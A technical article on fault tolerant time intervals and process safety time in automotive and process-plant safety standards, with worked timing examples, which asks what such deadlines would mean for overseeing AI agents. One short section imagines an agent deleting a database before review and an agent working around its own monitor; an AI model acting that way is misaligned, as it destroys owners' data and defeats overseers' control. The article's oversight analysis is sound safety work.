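# Fault tolerant time interval and process safety time: deadlines for detecting and stopping faults, and what they would require of oversight for AI agents

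## Faults, hazards and the race between them

In car engineering, the fault tolerant time interval is the time between a fault and the point at which someone can get hurt. Engineers in chemical plants and refineries call nearly the same thing the process safety time. A protective device has to detect the fault and finish dealing with it within that time. The same reasoning may apply to AI agents, which are AI models that take a sequence of actions through software tools with little or no human approval of each step.

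Both terms come from functional safety, a branch of engineering for which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the general standard. Its short guide, IEC (2004), defines functional safety as the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to the signals it receives. In the guide's example, a thermal sensor in an electric motor's windings that cuts the power before the motor overheats is functional safety, but special insulation that withstands the heat is not, although it could protect against the same hazard. Timing matters for the sensor and switch because they need time to act, whereas insulation protects passively. IEC treats functional safety as only one way of dealing with hazards and gives primary importance to other means, such as designing the hazard out.

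IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry. It is in its second edition, with a third due early in 2027 according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Individual industries build their own standards on it, such as IEC 61511 for process plants and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization published the second edition of ISO 26262 in December 2018.

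Adapting IEC 61508 to cars took more than a change of vocabulary, because the standard assumes equipment, such as an industrial plant, with a control system attached and safety functions that may sit in a separate protection system. The guideline volume of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles* (2018), points out that a car does not always allow this separation, because its safety depends on how the control systems themselves behave. For example, a faulty lane-keeping computer can steer the car out of its lane.

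### From a stuck valve to a fire

The running example is a pressure vessel from *Safety Life Cycle per IEC / ISA 61511* (Goteti, 2020). A controller holds the pressure at 3 bar by moving a control valve, and the vessel's maximum allowable working pressure is 5 bar. If the valve sticks open, the pressure climbs and the vessel may rupture. If the contents then ignite, there is a major fire. To prevent this, Goteti adds an automatic trip: a separate pressure sensor, a logic unit, and a shut-off valve that closes when the pressure passes 3.75 bar.

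The table defines the terms for this case. The first five definitions follow Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a glossary from a maker of safety-analysis software.

| Term | Meaning | In the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | An abnormal condition that can cause a part or a whole system to fail | The control valve sticks open |
| Failure | The loss or reduction of the ability to perform a required function | The controller can no longer hold 3 bar |
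| Hazard | A potential source of harm | Pressure beyond what the vessel can safely hold |
| Hazardous event | A hazard that occurs in a situation where it can hurt people or cause serious loss | The vessel ruptures with people nearby |
| Safe state | An operating mode without unreasonable risk | The shut-off valve is closed and the pressure has stopped rising |
| Safety mechanism | The function that detects a fault and brings the system to a safe state, or keeps it there | The trip: sensor, logic unit and shut-off valve |

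Whether something counts as a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If a valve's stem corrodes and the valve sticks, the corrosion is the fault and the sticking is the failure. For the whole pressure control system, though, the stuck valve is the fault. ISO's general rule is that failures at the component level are faults at the level of the whole item. Anyone timing the interval from fault to harm therefore has to specify which fault it starts from. Faults need not be mechanical, either. FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in a vocabulary for automated driving, covers both hardware and software faults, including intermittent ones.

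A hazard does not always end in an accident. ISO gives the example of a car that starts jerking, which might only be a nuisance in an empty car park but can cause a crash as the car pulls out to cross an intersection. The time available depends on both the fault and the situation, so the same fault can leave a driver plenty of time in one place and almost none in another.

Many safety mechanisms also detect a fault only through its effects. The trip on the vessel measures pressure, not the state of the control valve, and acts once the pressure is too high. According to Vestal and Falin, in *Applying Process Safety Time Concepts in Process Plant Applications*, detection in process plants most often means sensing that a measured quantity has left its normal range. Part of the time budget has therefore passed before the fault has an effect that the sensor can detect.

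The safe state is often a shutdown, as it is for the vessel. Goteti's shut-off valve closes when it loses power, so a power cut also leads to the safe state. Steering can't always be shut down safely. Becker, Brewer and colleagues studied generic steering designs for the US Department of Transportation in *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*. Ordinary electric power steering can switch off its motor and leave the driver with purely mechanical steering, which is heavier but works. A car that steers entirely by wire has no such fallback, so it must keep steering after a first electronic fault. If it can no longer do so safely, one option is to slow down gradually until it stops. Becker and colleagues call a design that retreats to a safe state fail-safe and one that keeps operating fail-operational. Both have deadlines, and even with a spare controller, they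 write, the switch to it has to happen fast enough to avoid provoking driver errors or violating a safety goal.

### Detection plus reaction

Let *D* be the time from the fault to its detection, *R* the time from detection to the safe state, and *H* the time from the fault to the hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The safety mechanism is fast enough only if

*D* + *R* < *H*

*Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (Mauser and Wagner, 2024) summarises ISO 26262 as requiring that the fault detection time interval plus the fault reaction time interval be less than the fault tolerant time interval. IEC 61511 uses the process safety time in place of *H*. The definitions differ in ways that affect when timing starts, but the inequality is central to both standards.

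Suppose, using invented rates, that after the valve sticks the pressure in the vessel climbs steadily from 3 bar at 0.05 bar a second, and that it becomes dangerous at 5 bar. The climb takes 40 seconds, so *H* is 40. The pressure reaches the trip point of 3.75 bar after 15 seconds, and the sensor and logic unit need one more second to register it, so *D* is 16. If the shut-off valve takes 20 seconds to close, *D* + *R* is 36 seconds and the trip succeeds with 4 seconds to spare. If a larger valve takes 30 seconds, the total is 46 seconds, and the pressure passes 5 bar while the valve is still closing. A lower trip point or a quicker valve would help, but faster electronics would make little difference because they account for only one second of the 46.

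Steering failures leave far less time. Kaihara, Kimura and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Design of Steering Systems for Autonomous Driving*, calculated that a self-driving car whose steering fails on a tight urban expressway curve at 50 km/h leaves its lane in 0.74 seconds. The car needs about half a second to settle once steering resumes, so the electronics have 0.24 seconds to restore steering. Their prototype constantly runs a second controller in step with the main one and completes the handover within 10 milliseconds of detecting the failure.

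The sum has to include every delay between the fault and the safe state. According to the IEC, a safety-related system includes everything it needs to carry out its function, from the sensor through the control logic to the final actuator, as well as any critical actions by a human operator. Mauser and Wagner note that delays in a car grow when many separate components contribute to one function. A fast sensor is therefore not enough to establish that the whole chain is fast enough.

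### Reliable but too late

Engineers specify how reliably a safety function must work separately from how quickly it must act. IEC 61508 grades the required likelihood that a safety function will work by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1, the lowest, to SIL 4, the highest. ISO 26262 uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) to grade how stringent the requirements and safety measures must be to avoid unreasonable risk, from A, the least stringent, to D, the most stringent.

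IEC's guide specifies speed and integrity separately in its example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the safety function must cut power to the motor and brake the blade to a stop within one second. The function must also meet SIL 2, which is a reliability requirement. A brake that always works but takes three seconds meets the reliability requirement but still leaves the operator's hand next to a moving blade.

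US rules for mechanical power presses express the same idea as a distance. A light curtain is a plane of light in front of the press that triggers a stop when a hand breaks it. According to the *Machine Guarding eTool* from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, the distance in inches from the curtain to the danger point must be greater than 63 times the press's stopping time in seconds. The rule assumes that a hand moves at 63 inches a second, so it is a version of the inequality, requiring the hand's travel time to exceed the press's stopping time. A press that takes half a second to stop needs its curtain more than 31.5 inches away. If the curtain is only 20 inches away, the hand arrives after 0.32 seconds, 0.18 seconds before the press stops. At that distance, even a curtain that detected every hand would not stop the press in time for a hand moving at the assumed speed.

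Real installations need more distance than that, so OSHA also gives a fuller formula, which meets an industry standard. It adds the response times of the curtain and the control system, an allowance for variation in the brake, and extra distance for how far a hand can reach in before the curtain detects it. Employers have to measure the stopping time with a device made for the purpose, and can use the same device later to check that the curtain is still far enough away.

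Goteti's figures for the vessel show how much risk a late trip adds. The pressure controller fails about once in ten years. The trip fails on one demand in a hundred, and so does a mechanical relief valve that opens at 4 bar. If ignition is certain, the chance of an explosion is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 100,000 per year, which just meets the target for an accident that kills one person. If the trip always works but always finishes too late, it removes none of the risk. Its 0.01 becomes 1, and the chance of an explosion rises to one in 1,000 per year, a hundred times the target.

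In its simplest form, the reliability calculation multiplies the rate of a device's undetected dangerous failures by half the interval between tests to get the average probability that the device fails on demand. Goteti shows that testing the sensor, logic unit and valve every month instead of every year raises one version of the trip from SIL 1 to SIL 2. The formula leaves out the time the valve takes to close, so the slow valve and the quick one can receive the same SIL. *Are Your Safeguards Fast Enough to Be Effective?* (Roche and Summers, 2017) therefore treats speed as part of whether a safeguard functions at all.

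A late response can still help. If the shut-off valve closes after the vessel has ruptured, it may still cut off the fire's fuel. Process engineers call this mitigation, which reduces the severity of an accident, and distinguish it from prevention, which reduces the frequency. They cannot credit a trip designed for prevention as preventive if it acts only in time to mitigate.

### Why the question arises for AI agents

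AI agents raise the same problem because they can act faster than people can follow, and because people or monitoring programs often review their actions only afterwards. If an agent deletes a database in seconds and a reviewer reads the record the next morning, the reviewer may judge every action correctly but still be too late to prevent the loss. The same arithmetic applies when the harm is not physical, and IEC notes that engineers can also use IEC 61508 for systems whose failure would have serious economic consequences. However, the standard does not cover the precautions needed to stop unauthorised people from damaging a safety system, and an agent that worked around its own monitor would resemble one of those people more than a failed component such as a stuck valve.

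## The fault tolerant time interval in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 names each quantity in the inequality *D* + *R* < *H*. *H* corresponds to the fault tolerant time interval (FTTI), which the standard's vocabulary volume defines as the shortest time from a fault in an item to when a hazardous event could occur if no safety mechanism acts (ISO, 2018). An item is a system or group of systems that performs a vehicle function, such as steering or braking. *D* is the fault detection time interval (FDTI), and *R* is the fault reaction time interval (FRTI). Their sum is the fault handling time interval (FHTI), which must be shorter than the FTTI.

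### Where each interval starts and ends

| Interval | Starts when | Ends when | Describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDTI | The fault occurs | The safety mechanism detects it | The safety mechanism |
| FRTI | The safety mechanism detects the fault | The item reaches a safe state or emergency operation | The safety mechanism |
| FHTI | The fault occurs | The item reaches a safe state or emergency operation | The safety mechanism |
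| FTTI | The fault occurs | A hazardous event becomes possible, if no safety mechanism acts | The item and its hazard |

Emergency operation is a temporary way of running safely, for items that cannot go straight to a safe state.

If a sensor in the accelerator pedal fails and reports a pressed pedal when the driver's foot is off it, the FDTI, the FHTI and the FTTI all start at that moment. A check then finds the fault, which ends the FDTI and starts the FRTI. The engine controller cuts the drive, and the FRTI and the FHTI both end once the engine has stopped pushing the car forward. The FTTI ends later, when an unprotected car could first have hurt someone. The margin is the time between the end of the FHTI and the end of the FTTI.

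Secondary accounts disagree on whether the FHTI starts at the fault or at its detection. ISO describes it as the sum of the FDTI and the FRTI, so it must start at the fault. If a mechanism takes 400 ms to detect a fault and 150 ms to react, its FHTI is 550 ms, which is too long for an FTTI of 500 ms. Someone who started the FHTI at detection would compare only the 150 ms reaction time with the FTTI and wrongly pass the design.

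ISO defines the FTTI as a minimum over all hazardous events. Its example is a brake failure, which has no effect until someone brakes. The FTTI has to cover a driver who is already braking hard when the failure occurs, even though a car with failed brakes could stand in a garage for a week without hurting anyone.

Because the FTTI is defined for a vehicle in which no safety mechanism acts, fitting a faster mechanism does not change it. Engineers can lengthen the FTTI only by changing the item or the situations in which it operates, for example by limiting how hard the motor can accelerate the car.

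*Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) adapts this timeline from cars to networks of connected devices, replacing the hazardous event with a failure and the safety mechanism with a "quality mechanism". The reaction must still succeed before the FTTI ends.

### What the 2018 edition clarified

The first edition, ISO (2011), appeared in November 2011, and ISO withdrew it when the second came out. It defined the FTTI as the time that one or more faults can be present in a system before a hazardous event occurs. That wording omits both the minimum and the condition that no safety mechanism acts, so a reader could apply it to a car whose safety mechanisms were working. The first edition also had terms for the reaction time and the interval between diagnostic tests, but none for the total detection time or for detection and reaction time combined.

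The 2018 edition defines the FDTI as independent of the diagnostic test time interval, which is the time between runs of a check. Under that edition, the FDTI can be the longer of the two if the check has to find the fault more than once before the system responds. A test that runs every 10 ms may therefore take more than 10 ms to detect a fault, which was easy to overlook when the standard had no separate term for detection.

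The change was part of a revision that altered 97 of the first edition's 142 terms, deleted seven and added 50, according to the Japanese Standards Association's guide to the second edition, *ISO 26262 第 2 版 解説書*. The FTTI is one of only three terms that the guide explains as relevant to the whole standard.

The 2018 definitions still apply, although a third edition is coming. ISO lists the 2018 vocabulary as published and "to be revised", a status it has had since July 2024.

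### A deadline of 500 ms

*FTTI*, an entry on a functional safety blog, gives the example of a safety goal to avoid unintended acceleration of the vehicle, with an integrity level of ASIL B and an FTTI of 500 ms. The section on estimating the time available covers how engineers would arrive at 500 ms. The other figures below are invented.

Suppose a check compares the pedal sensor with a second sensor every 10 ms, and the safety mechanism acts only after three failed checks in a row. In the worst case, the fault occurs just after a check has passed. The next three checks then fail 10, 20 and 30 ms after the fault, so the FDTI is 30 ms. If the fault occurs just before a check, detection takes only 20 ms, but the design has to allow for the worst case. If shutting off the drive takes another 280 ms, the FHTI is 310 ms, which leaves a margin of 190 ms.

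If the same check runs only every 100 ms, perhaps because the processor is busy, it still detects the same faults and the reaction is just as quick. But three failures now take up to 300 ms, so the total is 580 ms and the car can hurt someone 80 ms before the mechanism has finished.

In general, if a check runs every *T* milliseconds and has to fail *n* times in a row, the design is fast enough only if

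*n* × *T* + FRTI < FTTI

With *n* = 3 and a reaction of 280 ms, *T* has to be less than about 73 ms. The slower check could still meet the deadline if the mechanism acted after two failures instead of three, but the total would be 200 + 280 = 480 ms, leaving a margin of only 20 ms. The engineers could also keep all three confirmations and shorten the reaction to less than 200 ms. At a check interval of 10 ms, the mechanism could wait for up to 21 failures in a row and still keep the total under 500 ms.

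### Confirmation and false alarms

Engineers require repeated failures because a single check may fail when nothing is wrong. Suppose electrical noise makes one check in 10,000 fail this way, independently of the others. A check that runs every 10 ms runs 360,000 times an hour, so a car that cut its drive after every failed check would do so wrongly 36 times an hour. Requiring two failures in a row reduces this to about once in 280 hours, and requiring three, to about once in 2.8 million hours. Each extra confirmation delays the response to a real fault by only 10 ms.

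This calculation is too optimistic, because a single disturbance can last long enough to spoil several checks in a row. Three checks at intervals of 10 ms span only 20 ms, so a 25 ms dip in the supply voltage can make all three fail. The same dip could not spoil two checks 100 ms apart. The time spanned by the failed checks therefore matters at least as much as their number. If harmless disturbances can last up to 50 ms, a check that runs every 10 ms needs seven failures in a row, spanning 60 ms, to rule them out. Detection then takes up to 70 ms and the total rises to 350 ms, still well inside the deadline.

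Engineers call this filtering debouncing. ISO 26262 allows the FDTI to contain several test intervals for this purpose, if the test interval is sufficiently shorter than the FDTI. If there is only enough time for one check, the system cannot repeat it to confirm the fault.

Confirmation can also cause a real fault to be missed. If a fault is intermittent, for example because a component is about to break down, it may show up only in every other check, and a counter that returns to zero after each passed check will never reach three. One remedy is a counter that rises by two after a failed check, falls by one after a passed check, and triggers the reaction at six. Three failures in a row still trigger it at the third check, and a fault that appears in alternate checks triggers it at the ninth. Nine checks take 90 ms with a 10 ms check, for a total of 370 ms, but 900 ms with a 100 ms check,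 which is far too long. An FDTI is therefore valid only for the kinds of fault the engineer considered when calculating it.

How long a system can safely take to confirm a fault depends on what protects people in the meantime. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stops an industrial robot when a person comes too close. It has two independent computers, so if only one fails, the other can continue to protect people while the system detects the fault and restarts the faulty computer. Such a design can safely take longer to confirm a fault than the accelerator pedal can, because nothing else keeps the car from accelerating while the pedal's check counts failures.

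A false alarm can be dangerous. A car that wrongly cuts drive power while overtaking leaves its driver on the wrong side of the road, and a self-driving system that wrongly switches itself off leaves the car without a driver. For such a system, a confirmation time that is too long or too short can violate a safety goal.

### One deadline for the item, a share for each component

The 500 ms applies to the safety goal, and none of the components has an FTTI of its own. A safety goal is a top-level requirement derived from a hazard. ISO gives the example of an airbag, which can hurt someone by deploying when there is no crash, so the goal is that it deploys only in a crash that requires it. A design might use two accelerometers facing different ways and two firing circuits that must both close before the airbag deploys. A wrong reading from one accelerometer endangers someone only if the rest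 of the system lets it fire the airbag, so the time from fault to harm can be defined only for the airbag system in a vehicle.

ISO accordingly defines the FTTI only for the item. For a component, engineers can specify a maximum FHTI and the state the component must reach within that time. In the pedal example, the 280 ms of reaction might consist of 10 ms for the pedal unit to mark its signal as invalid, 20 ms for the message to cross the car's network, 50 ms for the engine controller to respond, and 200 ms for the engine's torque to decay. The supplier of the pedal unit would then receive a maximum FHTI of 40 ms, with 30 ms for detection and 10 ms for marking the signal. The required state is "signal marked invalid", which lets the engine controller bring the car to a safe state but is not itself a safe state for the car.

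The supplier can test those 40 ms on a bench without knowing anything about the car, but the car determines whether they are short enough. If the manufacturer puts the same pedal unit and reaction chain into a more powerful model with an FTTI of 300 ms, the total of 310 ms is too long.

*AXI-REALM* (2025) illustrates the division in a computer chip. It describes a unit that supervises data transfers inside the chip and gives each stage of a transfer a time budget. The worst-case detection time, measured from the fault, equals the largest of these budgets. In the test set-up, the processor core reacts at most 400 clock cycles after the fault, and the unit can reset the faulty device within two cycles of detecting it. These handling times are useful for a component and much shorter than waiting for a watchdog timer to restart the whole system. They do not show that any vehicle is safe, because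 the chip has no hazard of its own.

Conversely, a chip designer needs some idea of the deadline in the vehicle. *PEEK* (2026), which concerns error detection in powerful processors, puts the FTTI on the order of milliseconds. That may be a sensible working assumption for a processor, but it does not hold for cars in general, as the 500 ms example shows.

Denomme, Hooson and Winkelman (2019), in *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development*, write that ISO 26262 calls for engineers to identify and partition the FTTI but offers very little guidance on how. They propose a process that covers the whole of development.

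In practice, the shares do not always fit within the interval. Mauser and Wagner asked ten experienced engineers at Daimler Truck what they would do if they could not meet the FHTI that a safety goal requires. Six mentioned analysing the timing of the whole signal path. Five would give the safety-related tasks higher priority on the processor or balance its load better, and five would review the architecture and how it spreads the function over different computers. Three would reconsider how the safety goal is split. One would start by checking whether the FTTI was set properly. That is reasonable, since an early estimate may have been too cautious, but it is also the easiest way to remove an overrun on paper. A longer FTTI needs to be justified by new evidence about the vehicle, not by the difficulty of meeting the old one.

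### Mistaking the deadline for the response

Some published descriptions of the FTTI confuse it with the FHTI. In *Hybrid Modular Redundancy*, Rogenmoser, Tortorella and colleagues (2023) present a group of processor cores for spacecraft that can check one another's results. They write that the FTTI consists of the time to detect a fault, respond to it and re-establish a safe state. They add that engineers should minimise these times, and that their fast recovery hardware helps to reduce the FTTI.

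All of this is true of the FHTI but not of the FTTI. If the FTTI were the sum of detection and reaction times, the requirement that this sum be less than the FTTI would compare a number with itself. A mechanism that took a minute would have an FTTI of a minute, so there would be no fixed deadline for it to miss. The confusion also makes a short FTTI seem desirable, as a short FHTI is, when it actually means that the fault becomes dangerous quickly.

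In Rogenmoser and colleagues' measurements, when three cores work together, software needs 363 clock cycles to restore a faulty core, and the new hardware needs 24. At 430 MHz, that is about 0.84 microseconds against 0.056, and both are negligible compared with a deadline of 500 ms. The hardware matters far more when only two cores work together. If they disagree, neither core is known to be right, so without the hardware the only remedy is to restart the program. Recovery can then take almost as long as the program itself, which may be many seconds. By shortening the handling time, the hardware can allow a system to meet a deadline it would otherwise miss, but it doesn't change the deadline.

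Similar mistakes appear in other sources. *The Top 35 ISO 26262 acronyms and abbreviations*, a glossary from the chip technology company Arteris, describes the FTTI as the time between a fault and the system's being able to move to a safe state. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (Abella, Cazorla and colleagues, 2023) correctly defines the interval as the maximum time that can pass without a hazard, but then says it determines "the time needed to recover normal operation". The interval determines only the time allowed, since the time needed depends on the mechanism. An article in Autonomous Vehicle International assigns FTTIs to individual safety mechanisms. A number that would change if the safety mechanism were replaced with a faster one is not an FTTI.

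### Emergency operation

Cutting the drive is an adequate response to unintended acceleration, but a self-driving car on a motorway cannot respond to a steering fault by switching off its steering. For such cases, ISO 26262 defines emergency operation, a mode that begins after the reaction to a fault and keeps the item safe until it reaches a safe state. An item may need this mode because it cannot reach a safe state directly or in time, or because it cannot stay in one.

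Entering emergency operation ends the FRTI, so the switch to it has to be complete before the FTTI runs out. A second time limit then applies. The emergency operation time interval (EOTI) is the time the item actually spends in this mode, and the emergency operation tolerance time interval (EOTTI) is the longest time it can do so without unreasonable risk. A design that uses emergency operation therefore has to meet two conditions:

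FDTI + FRTI < FTTI

EOTI ≤ EOTTI

The limit exists because the item is usually less well protected in this mode. It may be running on its only remaining controller, or on one built to a lower integrity level. Suppose that the remaining controller fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours. The chance of such a failure is about one in six million over a minute and one in 10,000 over ten hours of driving, so the controller can be acceptable for pulling over but not for finishing the journey. ISO notes that emergency operation can count as safe because its duration is limited.

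*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter et al., 2020) describes a system of this kind that BMW was already testing on roads. Each of its two channels can drive the car. The nominal channel has its own sensors and separate computers for planning and vehicle control, and the fall-back channel has its own sensors and a single computer for both tasks. Each channel also has brakes and power steering. BMW did not duplicate the engine or motor, because a car is still safe if its drive unit shuts down.

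There are three fall-back modes. If something fails in the fall-back channel, the nominal channel carries on alone. If the nominal channel's computers fail but its brakes and steering still work, the fall-back computer can operate them. If the nominal channel is lost altogether, the car drives entirely on the fall-back channel. In each case the system asks the driver to take over, a step discussed in the section on human responders. If the driver doesn't take over within a certain time, the car takes emergency action such as slowing down.

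The safety goals in Schmid and colleagues' analysis each carry an FTTI:

| Safety goal | Integrity level | FTTI |
|---|---|---|
| Do not activate the system unless its components report that they are ready | ASIL B | 0 ms |
| Do not deactivate the system falsely | ASIL D | 0 ms |
| Prevent a collision from leaving the planned path in nominal operation | ASIL D | 0 ms |
| Activate a working fall-back after a failure | ASIL D | 200 ms |
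| Slow down after switching to a fall-back | ASIL B | 200 ms |
| Prevent a collision from leaving the planned path in fall-back operation | ASIL B | 0 ms |

An FTTI of zero leaves no time for detection and reaction, so the design has to prevent the violation from arising. For activation this is straightforward, because the system stays off until every component has reported that it is ready. For the two goals about leaving the planned path, zero is hard to accept as a physical estimate, because a car takes time to leave its lane (0.74 seconds in the expressway curve that Kaihara and colleagues analysed). Those zeros seem to reflect a decision not to rely on detecting the error afterwards, and to require instead that the active channel steer correctly.

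The goal about false deactivation carries the highest integrity level and allows no time at all, which shows how serious a false alarm can be in such a system. The system has to switch to a fall-back within 200 ms when there is a real failure, but it must not switch off when there is none. BMW's system uses debouncing to meet both requirements. In Schmid and colleagues' model, a component that stops receiving a signal waits for three missed transmissions before it treats the sender as failed. This wait and everything that follows it have to fit into the 200 ms.

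The last two goals in the table also explain why the fall-back can have a lower integrity level than nominal driving. The car slows down after the switch, which limits the risk.

### How BMW's engineers verified the switch-over

Seven small programs, spread over the car's control units, jointly control when to switch. Each keeps track of whether its part of the system is starting up, ready, active or passive. It sends its state to the others over the car's communication buses and changes state according to what it receives. When one program reports a failure or stops sending, the others have to shut down the affected channel and activate the right fallback.

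Together the programs have 30 individual states and more than 6,000 possible combinations of states. Schmid and colleagues write that the possible sequences may easily run into the billions, too many for failure mode and effect analysis, in which engineers list what can fail and work out the consequences.

They used model checking instead. The engineer writes a model of the system and states the requirements as logical formulas, and a program searches the model's possible behaviours for one that breaks a formula. One requirement was that after particular failures the system must be in the correct fall-back mode from five time steps before the end of the FTTI until five steps after it. A system that only passed briefly through the correct mode would fail. Other formulas prohibited the system from being in two modes at once, jumping back and forth between fall-backs, or returning to nominal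 operation by itself.

The search covered 48 single failures and all 2,256 ordered pairs of different failures, with failures occurring at any moment. Checking the pairs took seven days on an ordinary computer. Schmid and colleagues stopped at pairs because ISO 26262 treats combinations of three or more failures as safe unless the safety concept requires otherwise. They also assumed that a failure in one channel does not cause a failure in the other, which the design has to ensure separately.

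The search found one flaw. If a communication bus recovered from a failure at a specific moment, two operating modes became active at the same time. Schmid and colleagues call the case theoretical, but ordinary testing could easily miss such an error because it depends on precise timing and occurs during recovery, when the failure appears to be over.

The result supports the logic of the switch more strongly than its speed. In the model, all seven programs advance in step and each message takes exactly one time step to arrive, whereas real control units run at their own pace and share busy networks. Schmid and colleagues argue that trying every failure at every moment makes up for much of this simplification. But they warn that the time constraints need separate evaluation for each use, so a car built this way would also need measurements showing that it switches over in less than 200 ms.

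## Process safety time and where the clock starts

The corresponding deadline in IEC 61511 is the process safety time (PST). The standard covers chemical plants, oil refineries, paper mills, drug factories and other process industries. Primatech's *Changes in the second edition of IEC 61511* gives the current definition of the PST as the time from a failure in the process or its basic control system that could cause a hazardous event until that event occurs, if the safety instrumented function does not act.

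A safety instrumented function (SIF) consists of a sensor, a logic unit and a final element, such as a valve, that together prevent one hazardous event. The trip on the pressure vessel is a SIF. The basic process control system is the equipment that runs the plant from day to day, such as the controller that held the vessel at 3 bar. IEC (2016) defines it as a system that performs no SIF with a claimed safety integrity level (SIL) of 1 or higher.

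A note to the definition describes the PST as a property of the process only. It adds that detection and action together must be fast enough to prevent the hazardous event, allowing for any lag in the process, such as the time a vessel takes to cool.

Clause 10.3.2 of IEC 61511 lists 29 items that engineers must include in the specification for a safety system. The ninth is how quickly each SIF must respond to bring the process to a safe state within the process safety time. Ed Marszal, a member of the standard's committee, spent half an hour on this item in January 2025 on the podcast of his consultancy, Kenexis, and called process safety time one of the most confusing things in the standard.

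### Compared with the FTTI

The PST resembles a car's FTTI in most respects. Both are the time from when something goes wrong to the hazardous event if the protection does nothing, so fitting a faster valve does not lengthen the PST.

ISO defines the FTTI as the shortest such time, whereas IEC 61511 defines the PST only as a period between two events. The same reactor can overheat quickly or slowly depending on what went wrong, so one hazardous event can have several PSTs. EEMUA's *Process safety time*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, gives a nearly identical definition from IEC 61508 and adds that the safety system should respond quickly enough under worst-case conditions. The design therefore has to meet the shortest PST.

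An FTTI starts with a fault in the vehicle system under design, whereas a PST can start with a failure outside any control system. For example, a coolant pump may seize while every controller and sensor in the plant is working, so no electronic self-test would detect the failure. The SIF can detect it only after it has changed something that a sensor measures, which may take minutes. ISO 26262 counts such a delay as part of the fault detection time interval. Engineers who use IEC 61511 have to separate the delay from the rest of the PST themselves, and they disagree about how to do so.

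### A reactor that loses its cooling

Marszal illustrates the problem with a chemical reactor whose coolant pump fails. The coolant keeps flowing for a while. When it stops, heat from the reaction builds up, and the temperature rises out of its normal range and eventually reaches the trip point. Even then the SIF doesn't respond immediately, because the temperature sensor sits in a thermowell, a protective metal sleeve that has to warm up first. If nothing intervenes, the contents reach a temperature at which they decompose and heat themselves further. The pressure then rises until the vessel ruptures.

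In this example with invented figures, cooling stops one minute after the pump fails, and the temperature then rises from 80 °C by 2 °C a minute. The trip point is 90 °C, the sensor lags by one minute, and decomposition starts at 110 °C.

| Minutes after the pump fails | Temperature in the reactor | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 °C | The pump fails |
| 1 | 80 °C | Cooling stops |
| 6 | 90 °C | The reactor reaches the trip point |
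| 7 | 92 °C | The sensor's reading reaches the trip point |
| 16 | 110 °C | Decomposition starts |

The hazardous event is strictly the rupture, which comes somewhat after decomposition starts. But once the contents are heating themselves, closing a valve may no longer help, so this example treats the start of decomposition as the deadline. That makes the PST 16 minutes. The SIF cannot use the first seven minutes, so its equipment has the remaining nine.

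Marszal calls those nine minutes the maximum equipment response time (MERT). It starts when the temperature inside the thermowell is high enough to activate the SIF. Unlike the PST, it depends on how engineers design the protection. If they lower the trip point to 85 °C, the sensor's reading reaches it at minute 4.5 and the MERT grows to 11.5 minutes, while the PST stays at 16. But the lower trip point also makes a harmless fluctuation more likely to shut the reactor down.

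Part of the nine minutes may also be unusable, because the reactor does not become safe as soon as a valve moves. If the response is to inject a chemical that stops the reaction, and the chemical needs three minutes to spread through the vessel, the valve has to be open by minute 13, which leaves the equipment six minutes. Closing the feed valves instead might take longer to work, because the material already inside continues to react. Marszal's MERT runs until the vessel ruptures, so by his description a valve that opened one second before the rupture would count as in time. The note in the current standard is better on this point, because engineers following it would allow for process lag.

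A steady rise of 2 °C a minute is also too kind to the designer. Reactions speed up as they get hotter, so real runaways accelerate. Suppose instead that the rate is 2 °C a minute at 80 °C and doubles with every further 10 °C. The time to heat from 80 °C to a temperature *T* is then

(10 / (2 ln 2)) × (1 − 2^(−(*T* − 80)/10)) minutes

The reactor now reaches 90 °C about 4.6 minutes after the pump fails and 110 °C after 7.3 minutes. A one-minute sensor lag leaves the equipment only 1.7 minutes to respond. The PST has fallen by about half but the MERT by about four-fifths, because the heating accelerates and so shortens the last stretch most. During the sensor lag, the reactor heats by almost 5 °C instead of 2 °C.

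If the trip point were 100 °C, the sensor's reading would reach it at about 7.4 minutes, a few seconds after decomposition had started. The signal to close the valve would then come too late for any valve, however fast, even though the PST would still be 7.3 minutes and the valve closes in ten seconds.

### The dispute over the starting point

IEC 61511 starts the PST at the failure. In *Specifying SIF Response Time*, a briefing note for a group of functional safety specialists, Dearden (2022) deliberately measures the PST from the SIF's trip point to the hazard's consequence instead, because the time of the initiating event "may be indeterminate".

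His reason is practical. A pump that stops gives a clear starting time. But if deposits narrow a coolant pipe over several months, cooling does not fail on any particular day, and any PST counted from "the failure" would be arbitrary. The reactor passes 90 °C at a definite moment, whatever the cause.

PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from a refining trade magazine, keeps the standard's starting point and splits the PST in two. The time to trip runs from the initiating event to the trip point. The rest is the time available to the SIF, which PTQ calls the independent protective function safety time (IPF-ST). That is the same interval as Dearden's PST. The reactor with the steady temperature rise therefore has four deadlines, two of them called PST:

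| Source | Term | Starts when | Length in the reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61511 | PST | The pump fails | 16 minutes |
| Dearden | PST | The reactor reaches 90 °C | 10 minutes |
| PTQ | IPF-ST | The reactor reaches 90 °C | 10 minutes |
| Marszal | MERT | The sensor's reading reaches 90 °C | 9 minutes |

All of them give the same answer if the engineer measures the response time and the deadline from the same moment. Let *r* be the time the equipment needs after the sensor's reading reaches the trip point. The requirement is 7 + *r* < 16 from the pump failure, 1 + *r* < 10 from the trip point, and *r* < 9 from the sensor's reading, and the first two also simplify to *r* < 9.

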